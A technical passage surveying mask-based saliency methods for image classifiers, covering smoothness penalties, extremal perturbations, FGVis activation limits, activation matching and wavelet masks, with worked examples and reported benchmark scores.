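The first term is the size penalty. The second is total variation (TV), a sum over all pairs of neighbouring mask values. The mask m has only 28 × 28 values. The method enlarges the mask eightfold and blurs it, then shifts the photograph by τ pixels and applies the mask to it, producing the masked image e_τ.

The size penalty discourages unnecessary deletion but doesn't affect where the deleted pixels lie or what pattern they form. It is also weak at the usual λ₁ of 10⁻⁴. In the printed formula it applies to the coarse values, so deleting the entire image adds only 784 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.08. In practice, the penalty mostly matters when masks lower the class score by similar amounts.

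### The exponent in the smoothness penalty

Fong and Vedaldi set the exponent β to 3, so TV penalises sharp edges heavily and faint ripples very little. For example, in a full-resolution mask of 224 × 224 values where a random half are 0.99 and the rest are 1, about half of the roughly 100,000 pairs of neighbours differ by 0.01. With the usual λ₂ of 0.01, the penalty is 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5 for β = 1 and 50,000 × 0.01³ × 0.01 = 0.0005 for β = 3.

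The table compares this ripple with an ordinary square hole of 80 × 80 pixels:

| Full-resolution mask | TV penalty, β = 1 | TV penalty, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Faint ripple of 0.01 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| Square hole with hard edges | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Square hole with edges spread over 10 pixels | about 3.2 | about 0.03 |

In the linear example from the section on gradient descent, a ripple of this size improved the objective by almost 0.5. An exponent of 1 would prevent the ripple, but an exponent of 3 would not.

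However, an exponent of 1 would also rule out the hole at this weight, because the hole's penalty would be 3.2 and a probability can fall by at most 1. A tenfold smaller weight would reduce the penalty to 0.32 for the hole and 0.5 for the ripple, so the search could accept the hole and still reject the ripple. An exponent of 3 can't do this at any weight, since it always penalises the ripple less than the hole. It does favour gradual edges, though, which helps to prevent sharp marks like those in the sky photograph.

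Some later methods use an exponent of 1. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values to suppress isolated marks. Smoothness penalties are also still common in networks trained to produce masks. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains a masking network and a classifier together, and needs a smoothness term to remove high-frequency noise from the masks.

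### What the coarse grid and the jitter block

With β = 3, the coarse grid and the jitter must provide most of the protection against faint patterns. The grid reduces the number of free values from 50,176 to 784, so the search can no longer set each pixel according to the sign of its contribution. In the linear example, the grid alone reduced the effect of a faint pattern to about a tenth.

The enlargement and the blur of width 5 pixels restrict the mask further. If the enlargement is linear, the finished mask can change by at most about 0.07 from one pixel to the next, so going from fully kept to fully removed takes at least 14 pixels. Stripes that alternate between 0 and 1 on the coarse grid vary only between about 0.44 and 0.56 in the finished mask.

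Even a 28 × 28 mask, which has 784 values, can contain artifacts. In *iGOS++* (2021), Khorram, Lawson and Li show a mask of this size that lowered the class score without marking what the network needed to recognise the object. The network had misclassified that photograph with low confidence, and they report that iGOS++ generally works poorly when the prediction is wrong or the confidence is low.

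Jitter reduces the effect of patterns that need exact alignment with the photograph. Suppose a mask deletes a vertical whisker one pixel wide with a line of the same width. With shifts of 0 to 3 pixels, the line covers the whisker in only one of four horizontal positions, so the average drop in score is roughly a quarter of what it would be without jitter. The line has to be four pixels wide to cover the whisker in all four positions.

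Jitter probably adds little once the mask is coarse, because a three-pixel shift changes the mask value at any point of the photograph by about 0.2 at most. The formula also moves the photograph but not the mask relative to the network, so jitter misaligns patterns that fit the photograph's edges but not those that fit the network's grid, such as the checkerboards caused by downsampling.

### A check with simplified masks

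Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their masks depended on fine details. They blurred each finished mask again and made it binary by removing every pixel below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 0.95. They then applied these simplified masks to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. With each of their three fills, GoogLeNet's class probability fell quickly as the threshold rose.

This treatment should eliminate artifacts that rely on precise mask values or on the blurred fill used in the search. The result is good evidence that most of the masks marked regions that mattered, but weaker evidence about individual masks, because an average over 5,000 photographs can hide a minority of artifacts. A higher threshold also removes more of the photograph, which would lower the class probability somewhat wherever the removed pixels were.

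A second experiment deals with the last problem by comparing methods. Fong and Vedaldi drew the tightest box around the most important part of each map, blurred everything inside it, and looked for the smallest box that suppressed the class score by a given amount. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four suppression levels tested, from 80% to 99%. A box keeps none of the mask's internal pattern, so an artifact in that pattern was unlikely to produce this result.

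### A smoothness penalty that follows the image

Ordinary TV penalises a change in the mask wherever it occurs, including at the edge of an object, where an accurate mask has to change. Khorram and colleagues relax the penalty at such edges. Their bilateral TV is

Σᵤ exp(−∇I(u)²/σ²)·|∇M(u)|^β

where ∇I(u) is the change in the image at pixel u, ∇M(u) is the change in the mask, β is 2 and σ is 0.01. The exponential factor equals 1 where the image is uniform and approaches 0 where the image changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.01 between neighbouring pixels multiplies the penalty by 0.37, and a difference of 0.03 multiplies it by about 0.0001.

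The mask can therefore change freely at the edge of an insect's leg but not halfway along it. In a photograph of a tiger beetle, I-GOS marked scattered points that broke up the legs, and the classifier had very low confidence when given only those points. iGOS++ marked entire legs, and the classifier reached 99.2% confidence with 6% of the pixels. Part of the improvement comes from the preservation game, which iGOS++ also uses.

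To measure the contribution of bilateral TV, Khorram and colleagues removed it and left the rest of the method unchanged. The classifier was ResNet50:

| iGOS++ | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without bilateral TV | 0.025 | 0.674 | 0.081 | 0.683 |
| With bilateral TV | 0.033 | 0.726 | 0.093 | 0.728 |

Bilateral TV makes the deletion score slightly worse and the insertion score clearly better, as one would expect if it removes some artifacts. But the baseline had no smoothness penalty, so the scores don't show that following the image works better than ordinary TV. Khorram and colleagues support that claim with a visual comparison on the beetle image, where ordinary TV left the mask scattered at several penalty weights and bilateral TV did not.

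The penalty and the blurred fill are both likely to be weak safeguards in textured areas such as grass or fur. Neighbouring pixels there often differ by more than 0.03, which practically removes the penalty, and a blurred fill constrains the mask least in these areas.

### Extremal perturbations

Fong and colleagues' 2019 method, extremal perturbations, fixes the area of the mask in advance, so there is no size weight to choose. It searches for the mask that gives the highest class score, considering only masks that are smooth by construction.

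To enforce the area, they sort all the mask values from lowest to highest and compare the result with a template. For an area of 40%, the lowest 60% of the template's values are 0 and the rest are 1. The area loss is the sum of the squared differences. With five pixels, for example:

| | Sorted values | Area loss |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Mask A | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.27 |
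| Mask B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.20 |

Mask B has an average of exactly 0.4, so a rule that checked only the average would accept it. The area loss instead pushes the two highest values towards 1 and the others towards 0. This excludes faint patterns like the one on the tabby cat, where the mask values could all be just below 1. The exact weight of the loss hardly matters. Fong and colleagues start it at 300 and double it twice during the search, so that the final mask meets the constraint almost exactly.

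Smoothness comes from the way they build the mask. The search adjusts a small auxiliary mask m̄, and a kernel k spreads each of its values over the surrounding pixels. Ordinary blurring would average the overlapping contributions. Fong and colleagues take the largest one instead, an operation they call max-convolution:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v)·m̄(v)

Suppose m̄ is the one-dimensional mask (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Averaging with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), which keeps no pixel fully. Max-convolution with a kernel of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 gives (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0).

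They prove two properties for any kernel whose central value is 1. First, m is never smaller than m̄, so a value of 1 stays at 1. Second, if the kernel changes by at most K per pixel, so does the mask, because each product k(u − v)·m̄(v) changes by at most K per pixel and taking the largest of several such functions can't produce a steeper one. In the example, K is 0.5.

A strict maximum passes the gradient to only one auxiliary value at a time, which makes the search difficult. Fong and colleagues therefore use a weighted average that strongly favours the largest contributions. The proof covers only the strict maximum, so their actual masks have these properties approximately.

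The method searches separately for a mask at each of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image. The explanation is the smallest mask whose class score reaches that of the whole image.

Fong and colleagues also checked how often the strongest point of a map lay on the right object in photographs from the PASCAL VOC data set. A nearly binary mask has no single strongest point, so they added up masks of four different sizes and blurred the sum. With the classifier VGG16, their method was right 88.0% of the time, against 86.6% for Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from a late layer of the network. With ResNet50, their method scored 88.9% and Grad-CAM 90.4%. In this test the masks usually landed on objects, but an artifact on top of the right object would also count as a success.

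### When a small region outscores the whole image

A photograph of a porcupine had a higher class score when a mask kept about 15% of its area than when the entire photograph was shown. There are several possible explanations.

The region that a mask keeps may score higher than the whole photograph because the rest of the photograph contains evidence against the class. For example, if the parts of an image add 100 points to a class score and subtract 60, the whole image scores 40, but a region that adds 50 and subtracts 5 scores 45 by itself. In this case the mask is accurate, although it leaves out the opposing evidence.

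Alternatively, the blurred surroundings may raise the score. Photographers often leave the background of an animal out of focus, so a sharp animal on a blurred background may look more typical than the original image. The mask may instead have created an artifact. Its smoothness makes fine strokes unlikely, but the outline of the kept region could still resemble part of an animal. Maximising the score favours masks that produce any of these effects.

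The same photograph provides some evidence against an artifact. Fong and colleagues also reversed the masks, blurring the marked region and keeping everything else. When the marked region covered about 20% of the photograph, this lowered the score roughly as much as blurring the whole photograph. A pattern that only adds false evidence would not explain why blurring the region removes the real evidence.

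Small regions are often sufficient in other photographs too. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the I-GOS team searched a 7 × 7 grid without using gradients. In about 80% of the photographs, a region covering at most 20% of the area was enough to preserve 90% of the network's confidence. Such a coarse grid leaves little room for artifacts. However, preserving most of a probability is easier than exceeding the original raw score.

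Fong and colleagues also report that the score increased consistently with mask area in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. This doesn't settle the question, because they only compared areas below the one at which the score reaches that of the whole photograph, so the test would exclude the porcupine's excess. If they used their six standard areas, the test is also easy to pass. An image that reaches the full score at 20% has only two smaller masks to compare, and one that reaches it at 10% has only one, so it passes automatically.

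If an artifact or the blurred background causes the excess score, the mask reaches the required level too early, and the method reports a smaller region than the network needs.

### A single smooth outline

*Extremal Contours*, by Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, goes further and describes the whole mask by one closed curve. The curve has a centre c, and its distance from the centre depends on the angle θ:

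r(θ) = r₀ + Re Σₖ wₖ·exp(ikθ), for k = 1 to K

Here r₀ is the radius of a circle and the complex numbers wₖ add waves to it. The method limits the waves so that the radius stays positive. The mask has 2K + 3 free numbers, with two for the centre, one for the circle and two for each wave. Karimzadeh and colleagues normally use K = 5, which gives 13. Mask values are near 1 inside the curve and near 0 outside it. The edge starts out soft, which gives the search a useful gradient over most of the image, and sharpens as the search proceeds.

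Such a curve can't produce ripples, isolated dots or a sketched barn. A further penalty, Σₖ k²·|wₖ|², discourages rapid oscillations of the outline. The search ended on the same object from nine starting positions, with only small differences in shape.

The objective compares the network's internal summary of the original image with its summaries of the preserved and deleted versions, whereas most mask methods use a class score. The mask therefore shows what dominates the network's representation rather than why the network predicted a particular class.

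Karimzadeh and colleagues compared the curve with the smooth pixel mask of extremal perturbations on 100 ImageNet and 100 COCO photographs. COCO images often contain several objects. The table shows the share of the mask's total weight that lies inside the annotated object. DINO is a vision transformer trained without labels:

| Photographs and network | Smooth pixel mask | Single contour |
|---|---|---|
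| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| COCO, DINO | 0.538 | 0.652 |

The contour does better in three of four cases, but the confidence intervals overlap in all of them. The measure also favours compact shapes, since objects tend to be compact, and it counts any real use of the background as an error.

Results are inconclusive on faithfulness, which here means how well the marked importance predicts changes in the network's output. For ResNet-50, the smooth pixel mask scores 0.091 and the contour 0.050. For DINO, the contour scores 0.045 and the smooth pixel mask −0.052 in one table, but −0.033 and 0.010 in another table of the same comparison. The intervals in the second table include zero for both. The contour is clearly simpler, but these results don't show that it is more faithful.

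### Smoothness that allows sharp edges

Brinner and Zarrieß object that a coarse, blurred mask can't have a sharp edge even where a sharp edge would be best. Their method lets the search choose how smooth the mask should be at each point. Every pixel i has a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and the mask value at pixel j is

mⱼ = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ·exp(−d(i, j)²/σᵢ))

where d(i, j) is the distance between the pixels and the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a width of 20, a pixel has 64% of its full influence at a distance of three pixels. With a width of 2, it has about 1%.

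The objective rewards large widths through the term −1.2 × (average of log σᵢ). Narrowing every width from 10 to 1 would worsen the objective by about 2.8, but narrowing only the widths along an object's edge would make little difference. A second term, with a weight of 10, penalises the average squared difference between neighbouring mask values. This term would add only 0.0005 for the faint ripple in the earlier example, so the widths must provide most of the protection against such ripples.

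The method has two free numbers per pixel, twice as many as an unrestricted mask. It relies on penalising irregular masks rather than ruling them out.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs, averaging over four fills. They measured how much confidence the network lost when it saw only the most important pixels, so lower is better. With ResNet-101, the new masks had an average loss of 0.196, compared with 0.260 for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 0.197 for Grad-CAM. With a vision transformer, the loss was 0.139, compared with 0.174 for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 0.161 for Grad-CAM. When they removed the important pixels instead, the new masks were only slightly better than Fong and Vedaldi's, and some gradient-based methods did better than both.

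The method also combines both games and, for ResNet-101, three different fills, so the improvement may not come from the new form of smoothness. Brinner and Zarrieß tested the width term separately only on text. Without it, a score for overlap with passages people marked in film reviews fell from 0.163 to 0.091. Computing a mask for one photograph takes about a minute.

In some images, the mask's smoothness should follow a known structure. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) explains a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. The classifier's input images show blood vessels on a black background, and doctors look for vessels that are unusually wide or twisted. The method restricts the mask to vessel pixels, keeps at most half of them, and applies TV with an exponent of 1.

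A limit on the number of kept pixels is hard to combine with gradient descent, so the method works with three copies of the mask. In each of 50 rounds, it does the following:

1. It adjusts the first copy by gradient descent to improve the classification and the smoothness, while keeping it close to the other two.
2. It updates the second copy by keeping only the permitted number of highest values and setting the rest to zero.
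3. It updates the third copy by clipping all values to the range from 0 to 1.
4. It records the remaining differences between the copies, which adds pressure on them to agree in the next round.

On 100 test images, the method did better than nine others at preserving the diagnosis with few pixels and at destroying it by removing few. It also produced longer, wider and more twisted connected stretches of vessel, although the objective has no term for these properties. Sunger and colleagues found that extremal perturbations broke up the vessels, and they attribute this to smoothing a mask that isn't smooth to begin with. On photographs of clothing, two simpler methods did better at destroying the prediction.

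The comparison favours the new method because most of the others can also mark the background. In one test, Sunger and colleagues dropped the restriction to vessels and used a black fill for extremal perturbations. Their masks still stayed on the vessels, while the extremal masks spread into the background. Those background marks can't be artifacts that alter the image, because replacing black with black has no effect. They are more likely a by-product of the fixed area and the smoothing.

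### What smooth masks miss

The effect of resolution is visible in results that Khorram and colleagues report for ResNet50:

| Method | Deletion, 7 × 7 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 7 × 7 | Insertion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.226 | 0.115 | 0.047 | 0.600 | 0.556 | 0.496 |
| I-GOS | 0.161 | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.663 | 0.599 | 0.585 |
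| iGOS++ | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.733 | 0.728 | 0.726 |

For the two older methods, a coarser mask improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score. A coarse mask has to remove a whole area to hide a small feature, but the network can recognise the area it marks more easily. iGOS++ scores almost as well on insertion at full resolution as it does with a coarser mask. Its preservation game and bilateral TV seem to replace much of the protection that the other methods get from a coarse grid.

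Smoothing causes the most trouble for thin structures. With Fong and Vedaldi's enlargement and blur, setting a single column of the coarse grid to 0 lowers the finished mask only to about 0.47 at the column's centre. To remove a whisker completely, the search has to delete several columns and much of the surrounding face. *Extremal Contours* has similar trouble with elongated objects, even when it uses several contours, and its single contour can't represent holes or deep indentations.

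Small objects can disappear from the explanation. Fong and Vedaldi found that their method produced no clear mask for very small objects, and they attributed this to the size and smoothness penalties. Fixing the mask's area causes the opposite problem, because the mask can be larger than the object. If an object covers 1% of a photograph and the mask must cover 5%, at least four fifths of the mask lies on something else. Fong and colleagues used areas as small as 1.8% for COCO because its objects are smaller.

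Overlapping patterns are hard to separate with any mask that has one value per pixel. If an animal stands behind a wire fence, a full-resolution mask can remove the wires and keep the animal between them, but a coarse mask affects both alike. Even a full-resolution mask can't separate the texture of the animal's fur from its body shape, because both are in the same pixels.

Small details sometimes affect a classifier's output, and a coarse mask can miss them. Khorram and colleagues applied iGOS++ to a classifier that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using masks of 32 × 32 values. In some images, the mask highlighted a letter "R" printed on the X-ray. Grad-CAM's 8 × 8 map was too coarse to single it out. The researchers then blurred several X-rays completely, which made the classifier label them as normal. When they restored only the printed text, the classifier labelled the images as COVID-19,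 even those from patients with a different kind of pneumonia. After they removed the printed characters from the data and retrained the classifier, its recall rose from 91.85% to 94.49%.

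## Blocking features the original image did not have

Smooth and coarse masks guard against artifacts by limiting the mask's shape, so they can miss details as small as a letter printed on an X-ray. FGVis, a 2019 method by Wagner and colleagues, allows any shape but limits how the masked image can activate the network. It uses a separate mask value for each colour channel of each pixel, or 150,528 values for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The mask can therefore change a pixel's hue as well as its brightness, which would give the search even more ways to produce artifacts if activations were not limited.

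### Limits for every neuron

A neuron in a convolutional network responds to a feature at one position in the image, such as an edge or part of an object. Wagner and colleagues want the masked image to contain only features that the original has in the same place. If h(x) is the neuron's activation (its output) for the original image and h(e) its activation for the masked image, the limits are

0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x), if h(x) is zero or positive

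h(x) ≤ h(e) ≤ 0, if h(x) is negative

For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 on the original can have any activation from 0 to 2 on the masked image. A neuron with an activation of 0 on the original must stay at 0. The limits apply to the output of every nonlinearity except the final classification layer. In the ImageNet classifiers tested, these nonlinearities are ReLUs, which replace negative values with 0, so only the first line applies. The second line is needed for networks whose neurons can have negative activations, such as the one trained to detect an eye disease.

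One way to impose such limits is to penalise activations that exceed them, but this adds another weight to choose. Another is to add a layer after each nonlinearity that clamps every activation to its permitted range. Wagner and colleagues rejected this because it changes the architecture of the network they want to explain. If a neuron with a limit of 0.2 had an activation of 0.9, the later layers would receive 0.2, and the class score could differ from the one the real network gives the same masked image.

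They therefore leave the forward pass alone and filter the gradients in the backward pass:

γ = γ̄ · [h(e) ≤ max(0, h(x))] · [h(e) ≥ min(0, h(x))]

Here γ̄ is the gradient that reaches the neuron from the later layers, and γ is the gradient it passes back towards the image. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. A neuron outside its limits therefore passes back no gradient. The filter does not affect the size penalty, because that penalty's gradient doesn't run through the network.

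With ReLUs, no gradient passes through neurons that were inactive on the original image under this rule. The ReLU passes back no gradient while such a neuron is off, and the filter blocks the gradient when the masked image turns the neuron on.

### One neuron, step by step

Suppose a neuron detects an edge between two neighbouring pixels, with the activation

h = max(0, 2·e₁ − 2·e₂)

and each unit of activation raises the class score by 5. Pixel values are relative to the grey fill, so the fill is 0. In the photograph the pixels have values of 0.8 and 0.7, which gives a faint edge with an activation of 0.2. The permitted range is therefore 0 to 0.2.

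The search starts from mask values of 0.9 and 1 and adjusts them to raise the class score. The masked pixels are 0.72 and 0.70, which give an activation of 0.04. This activation is within the limits, so the gradient passes. The gradient is 5 × 2 × 0.8 = 8 for the first mask value and 5 × (−2) × 0.7 = −7 for the second. With a step size of 0.01, the mask values become 0.98 and 0.93, the masked pixels 0.784 and 0.651, and the activation 0.266.

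The activation is now above its limit, so the filter sets the gradient to zero and the neuron has no further influence on the mask. Without the filter, the search would keep strengthening the edge, and after 15 steps it would have deleted the second pixel completely. The activation would then be 1.6, eight times its value in the photograph.

However, the filter leaves the activation at 0.266, which is still too high. It blocks gradients in both directions, so it can't push a neuron back into its range. Other neurons that share the same pixels can raise the activation further, because their gradients still pass. The filter discourages new features but doesn't guarantee that the final image has none.

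Wagner and colleagues reduce the risk of overshooting by dividing each gradient by its largest value, so no mask value changes by more than the learning rate in one step. They don't report how many neurons end up outside their limits. Anyone with access to the network could count them by running it on both images.

### A limousine in a photograph of a lizard

To test the filter, Wagner and colleagues tried to explain classes that the photographs didn't show. A sound method should find no convincing mask for such a class. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly with at least 0.995 confidence, and normally targeted the class to which it assigned the lowest probability. They used the generation game, a variant of the preservation game in which the search starts from a plain grey image and adds pixels. They also dropped the size penalty to make false explanations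 easier to produce.

In a second version, they replaced the photographs with a single black image and tried to explain 998 different classes. The table shows how often the search produced the false class:

| Classifier | Photographs, no filter | Photographs, filter | Black image, no filter | Black image, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
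| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% |

The 0.2% for VGG16 corresponds to two photographs. The network's confidence in both false classes was low, and Wagner and colleagues assume that the photographs contained some evidence for them. Their explanation can't account for the two successes with the black image, one for AlexNet and one for VGG16, because a black image shows no object. Even so, the difference between 100% and almost 0% is far too large to be due to chance. If a search fails 1,000 times out of 1,000, its true success rate is probably below about 0.3%.

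One example is a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard. Without the filter, the search for the class "limousine" produced a masked image that VGG16 classified as a limousine with a probability of 1. The image consisted mainly of artificial structures, which were so faint that the researchers had to amplify the mask sevenfold to make them visible. With the filter, the image stayed grey.

The filter also changed the explanation for the correct class. The mask showed a recognisable lizard with the filter and was much sparser without it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the unfiltered search added structures that let it preserve the class with fewer pixels. If they are right, a small mask is not necessarily precise, and artifacts can distort explanations of correct predictions too.

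The filter keeps this particular search from reaching false masks, which is enough for an explanation method because users see only the masks that the search returns. False masks are still in the set of possible masks, since the unfiltered search found one every time.

The test is less informative for false classes that resemble the true one. A limousine shares few features with an agama, so most of the neurons that could support "limousine" were probably inactive on the photograph. Another species of lizard would share many of the agama's features, and a mask could keep those and remove the ones that distinguish the two species while staying within the limits for every neuron.

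### What a low deletion score can hide

Wagner and colleagues also compared FGVis with four other methods on the deletion score, where lower is better. They ranked the pixels by their mask values, averaged over the colour channels, and replaced the removed ones with grey. RISE, which averages random masks, did best among the other methods:

| Classifier | RISE | FGVis |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.1076 | 0.0644 |
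| VGG16 | 0.0980 | 0.0636 |

The FGVis paper attributes the lower scores to the fine detail in its masks. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison also favours FGVis, because its masks for this test came from the deletion game with a grey fill, which optimises something very close to what the score measures. RISE doesn't optimise a mask.

Fong and Vedaldi's masks, which used no such filter, also beat RISE on deletion but did worse on insertion. Qi and colleagues found a clearer example of this pattern in integrated gradients used as a map without mask optimisation. On ResNet50, these maps beat RISE on deletion (0.091 against 0.120) but did much worse on insertion (0.292 against 0.564). Gupta and colleagues found the deletion score uninformative in most of their comparisons, because most methods did no better than a random mask.

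The filter is also a weaker safeguard in the deletion game than in the generation game. Its limits let any activation fall to zero, so a mask can break up a feature, such as an insect's leg, instead of covering it. A faint pattern that slightly weakens many supporting neurons would also stay within the limits. The filter does make it harder to lower the class score by drawing a rival object. An insertion score would help to detect broken features, but Wagner and colleagues report only deletion scores.

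Two other results give better evidence that the fine details are real. In preservation masks for VGG16, yellow dominated the explanations of school buses, while those of minivans consisted mostly of edges. When Wagner and colleagues swapped the colour channels of the photographs, only 8.3% of the 42 correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the 21 minivans. This check doesn't use a mask, so artifacts can't have influenced it.

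The other result comes from 89 retinal photographs in which experts had marked signs of diabetic eye disease. FGVis detected red small dots, which often cover only a few pixels, in 86% of the images that contained them. An earlier study that used a coarse map from a late layer of the network had detected them in 50%. The coarse map did better on the other three kinds of lesion. For haemorrhages, it detected 97.2% and FGVis 90.5%. Detection required a 50% overlap with the marked area, which Wagner and colleagues consider too strict for such fine masks.

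### Real features that mislead

Even if every activation stayed within its limits, so that the masked image contained only features of the original, the mask could still surprise a person, because networks sometimes rely on features that people would ignore. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for small sets of pixels that are enough for a confident prediction. They left these pixels unchanged and replaced all the others with the average colour.

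On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 classified images reduced to 5% of their pixels with 92.5% accuracy, the same as for whole images. Four people who saw such images got 19.2% right on average, where guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, the classifier Inception v3 needed an average of about 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were mainly on the edge of the plate and on the table in a photograph of a pizza, and in the sky in one of a traffic light.

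Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels carry real statistical patterns of the data set. They trained new classifiers on the 5% images alone to test this, and a new ResNet20 again reached 92.5% accuracy. But Rong and colleagues showed, with masks for the same data set, that the positions of the kept pixels can also reveal the class, so part of this accuracy may come from the masks.

Other findings suggest that some of the patterns may be closer to artifacts. When one ResNet18 selected the pixels, it classified the resulting images with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights reached 25.8% on the same images. Isolated pixels on a grey background also create contrasts that the photograph lacked. Some of these images might therefore exceed FGVis's limits, even though every visible pixel has its original value.

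A mask can also mislead by hiding evidence against the class. The filter does not prevent this, because it allows activations to fall.

FGVis also needs more access to the model than many other methods, because it records the original image's activations throughout the network and intervenes in the backward pass. Someone who can only submit images to a classifier and read its output can use RISE or LIME but not FGVis. For anyone who has the network's weights, the extra requirement is modest, since all gradient-based mask searches need a backward pass.

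### Penalising every change in activation

In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) restrict activations in both directions. They look for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification and map where that change is largest, rather than computing a mask.

An ordinary adversarial attack does much the same, but its changes rarely concentrate on the object. Elliott and colleagues attribute this partly to exploding gradients, which means that a small change can grow at every layer. If each layer enlarged a change by a factor of 1.5, it would be more than 650 times as large after 16 layers. To make such changes unattractive, they minimise

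(M(x′) − T)² + λ′·Σₗ ‖hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x)‖² + λ·‖x′ − x‖²

where x′ is the altered image and hₗ stands for all the activations in layer l. M is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. In most of the experiments its target T is −2, so the original class has to lose by a clear margin. The middle term gives the method its name, because it keeps x′ within a ball around the original image, with distance measured by the network's activations. The last term keeps the change in the pixels small.

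Running the method with and without the middle term shows its effect:

| Measure | Without activation penalty | With activation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Error in locating objects | 46% | 43% |
| Deletion score | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Insertion score | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Strongest point on the right object | 81.2% | 85.1% |

All four measures improve. The joint improvement in deletion and insertion is the most informative, because a penalty that merely blurred the map would probably worsen deletion. The gain in locating objects is less certain, because Elliott and colleagues used half of the 2,000 test photographs to choose which layers to penalise.

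They also included a baseline that ignores the classifier and marks where a photograph differs from a blurred copy of itself. It had a deletion score of 0.14 and an insertion score of 0.59. Their own map, smoothed by the same amount, scored 0.11 and 0.62, so it did only slightly better than a map that contains no information about the network.

The altered images still look the same as the originals to a person. Elliott and colleagues take this as a sign that exploding gradients only partly explain adversarial examples, and that many tiny changes can still add up. Their maps sometimes mark neighbouring objects, such as children next to a tricycle. This could be an error, or the classifier may use the children as evidence of the tricycle.

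*Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* applies a similar penalty to a mask. It trains a small network for each photograph to produce a mask whose masked image has nearly the same activations as the original. The penalty is

Σₗ αₗ·d(hₗ(x), hₗ(e))

where αₗ is the weight of layer l and d is a measure of distance, such as the mean squared difference. Further terms preserve the predicted class and the probabilities of all classes, keep the mask small, smooth and close to binary, and require the prediction to survive when random noise fills the removed area.

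Matching penalises the removal of features, which FGVis allows. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on the original image, raising it to 3 gives a squared difference of 1, while lowering it to 0 gives 4. FGVis would block the increase and allow the drop to 0. Any mask that removes the background has to silence the neurons that respond to the background, so the matching penalty discourages small masks.

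*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), a follow-up to the first paper, confirms this with an ablation. With only the matching terms, the mask kept nearly the whole image. The smoothness penalty was also needed to get masks without noise, so matching activations doesn't replace the usual safeguards.

With all the terms in place, the masks can be very small. For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a breed of dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels, and ResNet-18's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. In another example, the classifier ConvNeXt's confidence in "Granny Smith" rose from 0.10 to 0.62. Suhail and colleagues attribute the dog's higher score to the removal of irrelevant background, but an artifact could have the same effect. The rises are also surprising because the objective explicitly rewards keeping all the probabilities unchanged.

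The masks also depend on weights that differ from image to image. In the published examples on ImageNet photographs, the weight of the size penalty ranges from 5.3 to 80. Suhail and colleagues present this as an advantage, because users can choose how compact an explanation should be. But users can also keep adjusting the weights until the mask looks plausible. Neither paper tests whether the method can produce a mask for a class that the photograph doesn't show, so it is unclear how well matching prevents false explanations.

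## Masking wavelets and shearlets instead of pixels

FGVis and activation matching limit a network's activations to keep a mask from adding new features. Another approach treats the image as a sum of small patterns that differ in size, place and direction, and uses a mask that can weaken each pattern separately. Kolek and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 with CartoonX, and followed it with WaveletX and ShearletX in 2022. This kind of mask can separate things that occupy the same pixels, such as an animal's fur texture and body shape, which no pixel mask can do. It also leaves less room for artifacts, because it can only weaken patterns already in the photograph.

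### An image as a sum of patterns

A wavelet is a small pattern whose bright and dark parts cancel out on average, and its coefficient measures how strongly the pattern appears at one place in an image. The simplest is the Haar wavelet, which compares two neighbouring areas. For example, four coefficients describe a row of four pixels with brightnesses of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0:

| Pattern | Calculation | Coefficient |
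|---|---|---|
| Average | mean of all four pixels | 0.6 |
| Coarse contrast | half the difference between the left and right pairs' means | 0.2 |
| Fine contrast, left pair | half the difference between pixels 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Fine contrast, right pair | half the difference between pixels 3 and 4 | 0.4 |

Adding and subtracting these numbers restores the row exactly. The third pixel, for instance, is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8. (Practical transforms also rescale the coefficients.)

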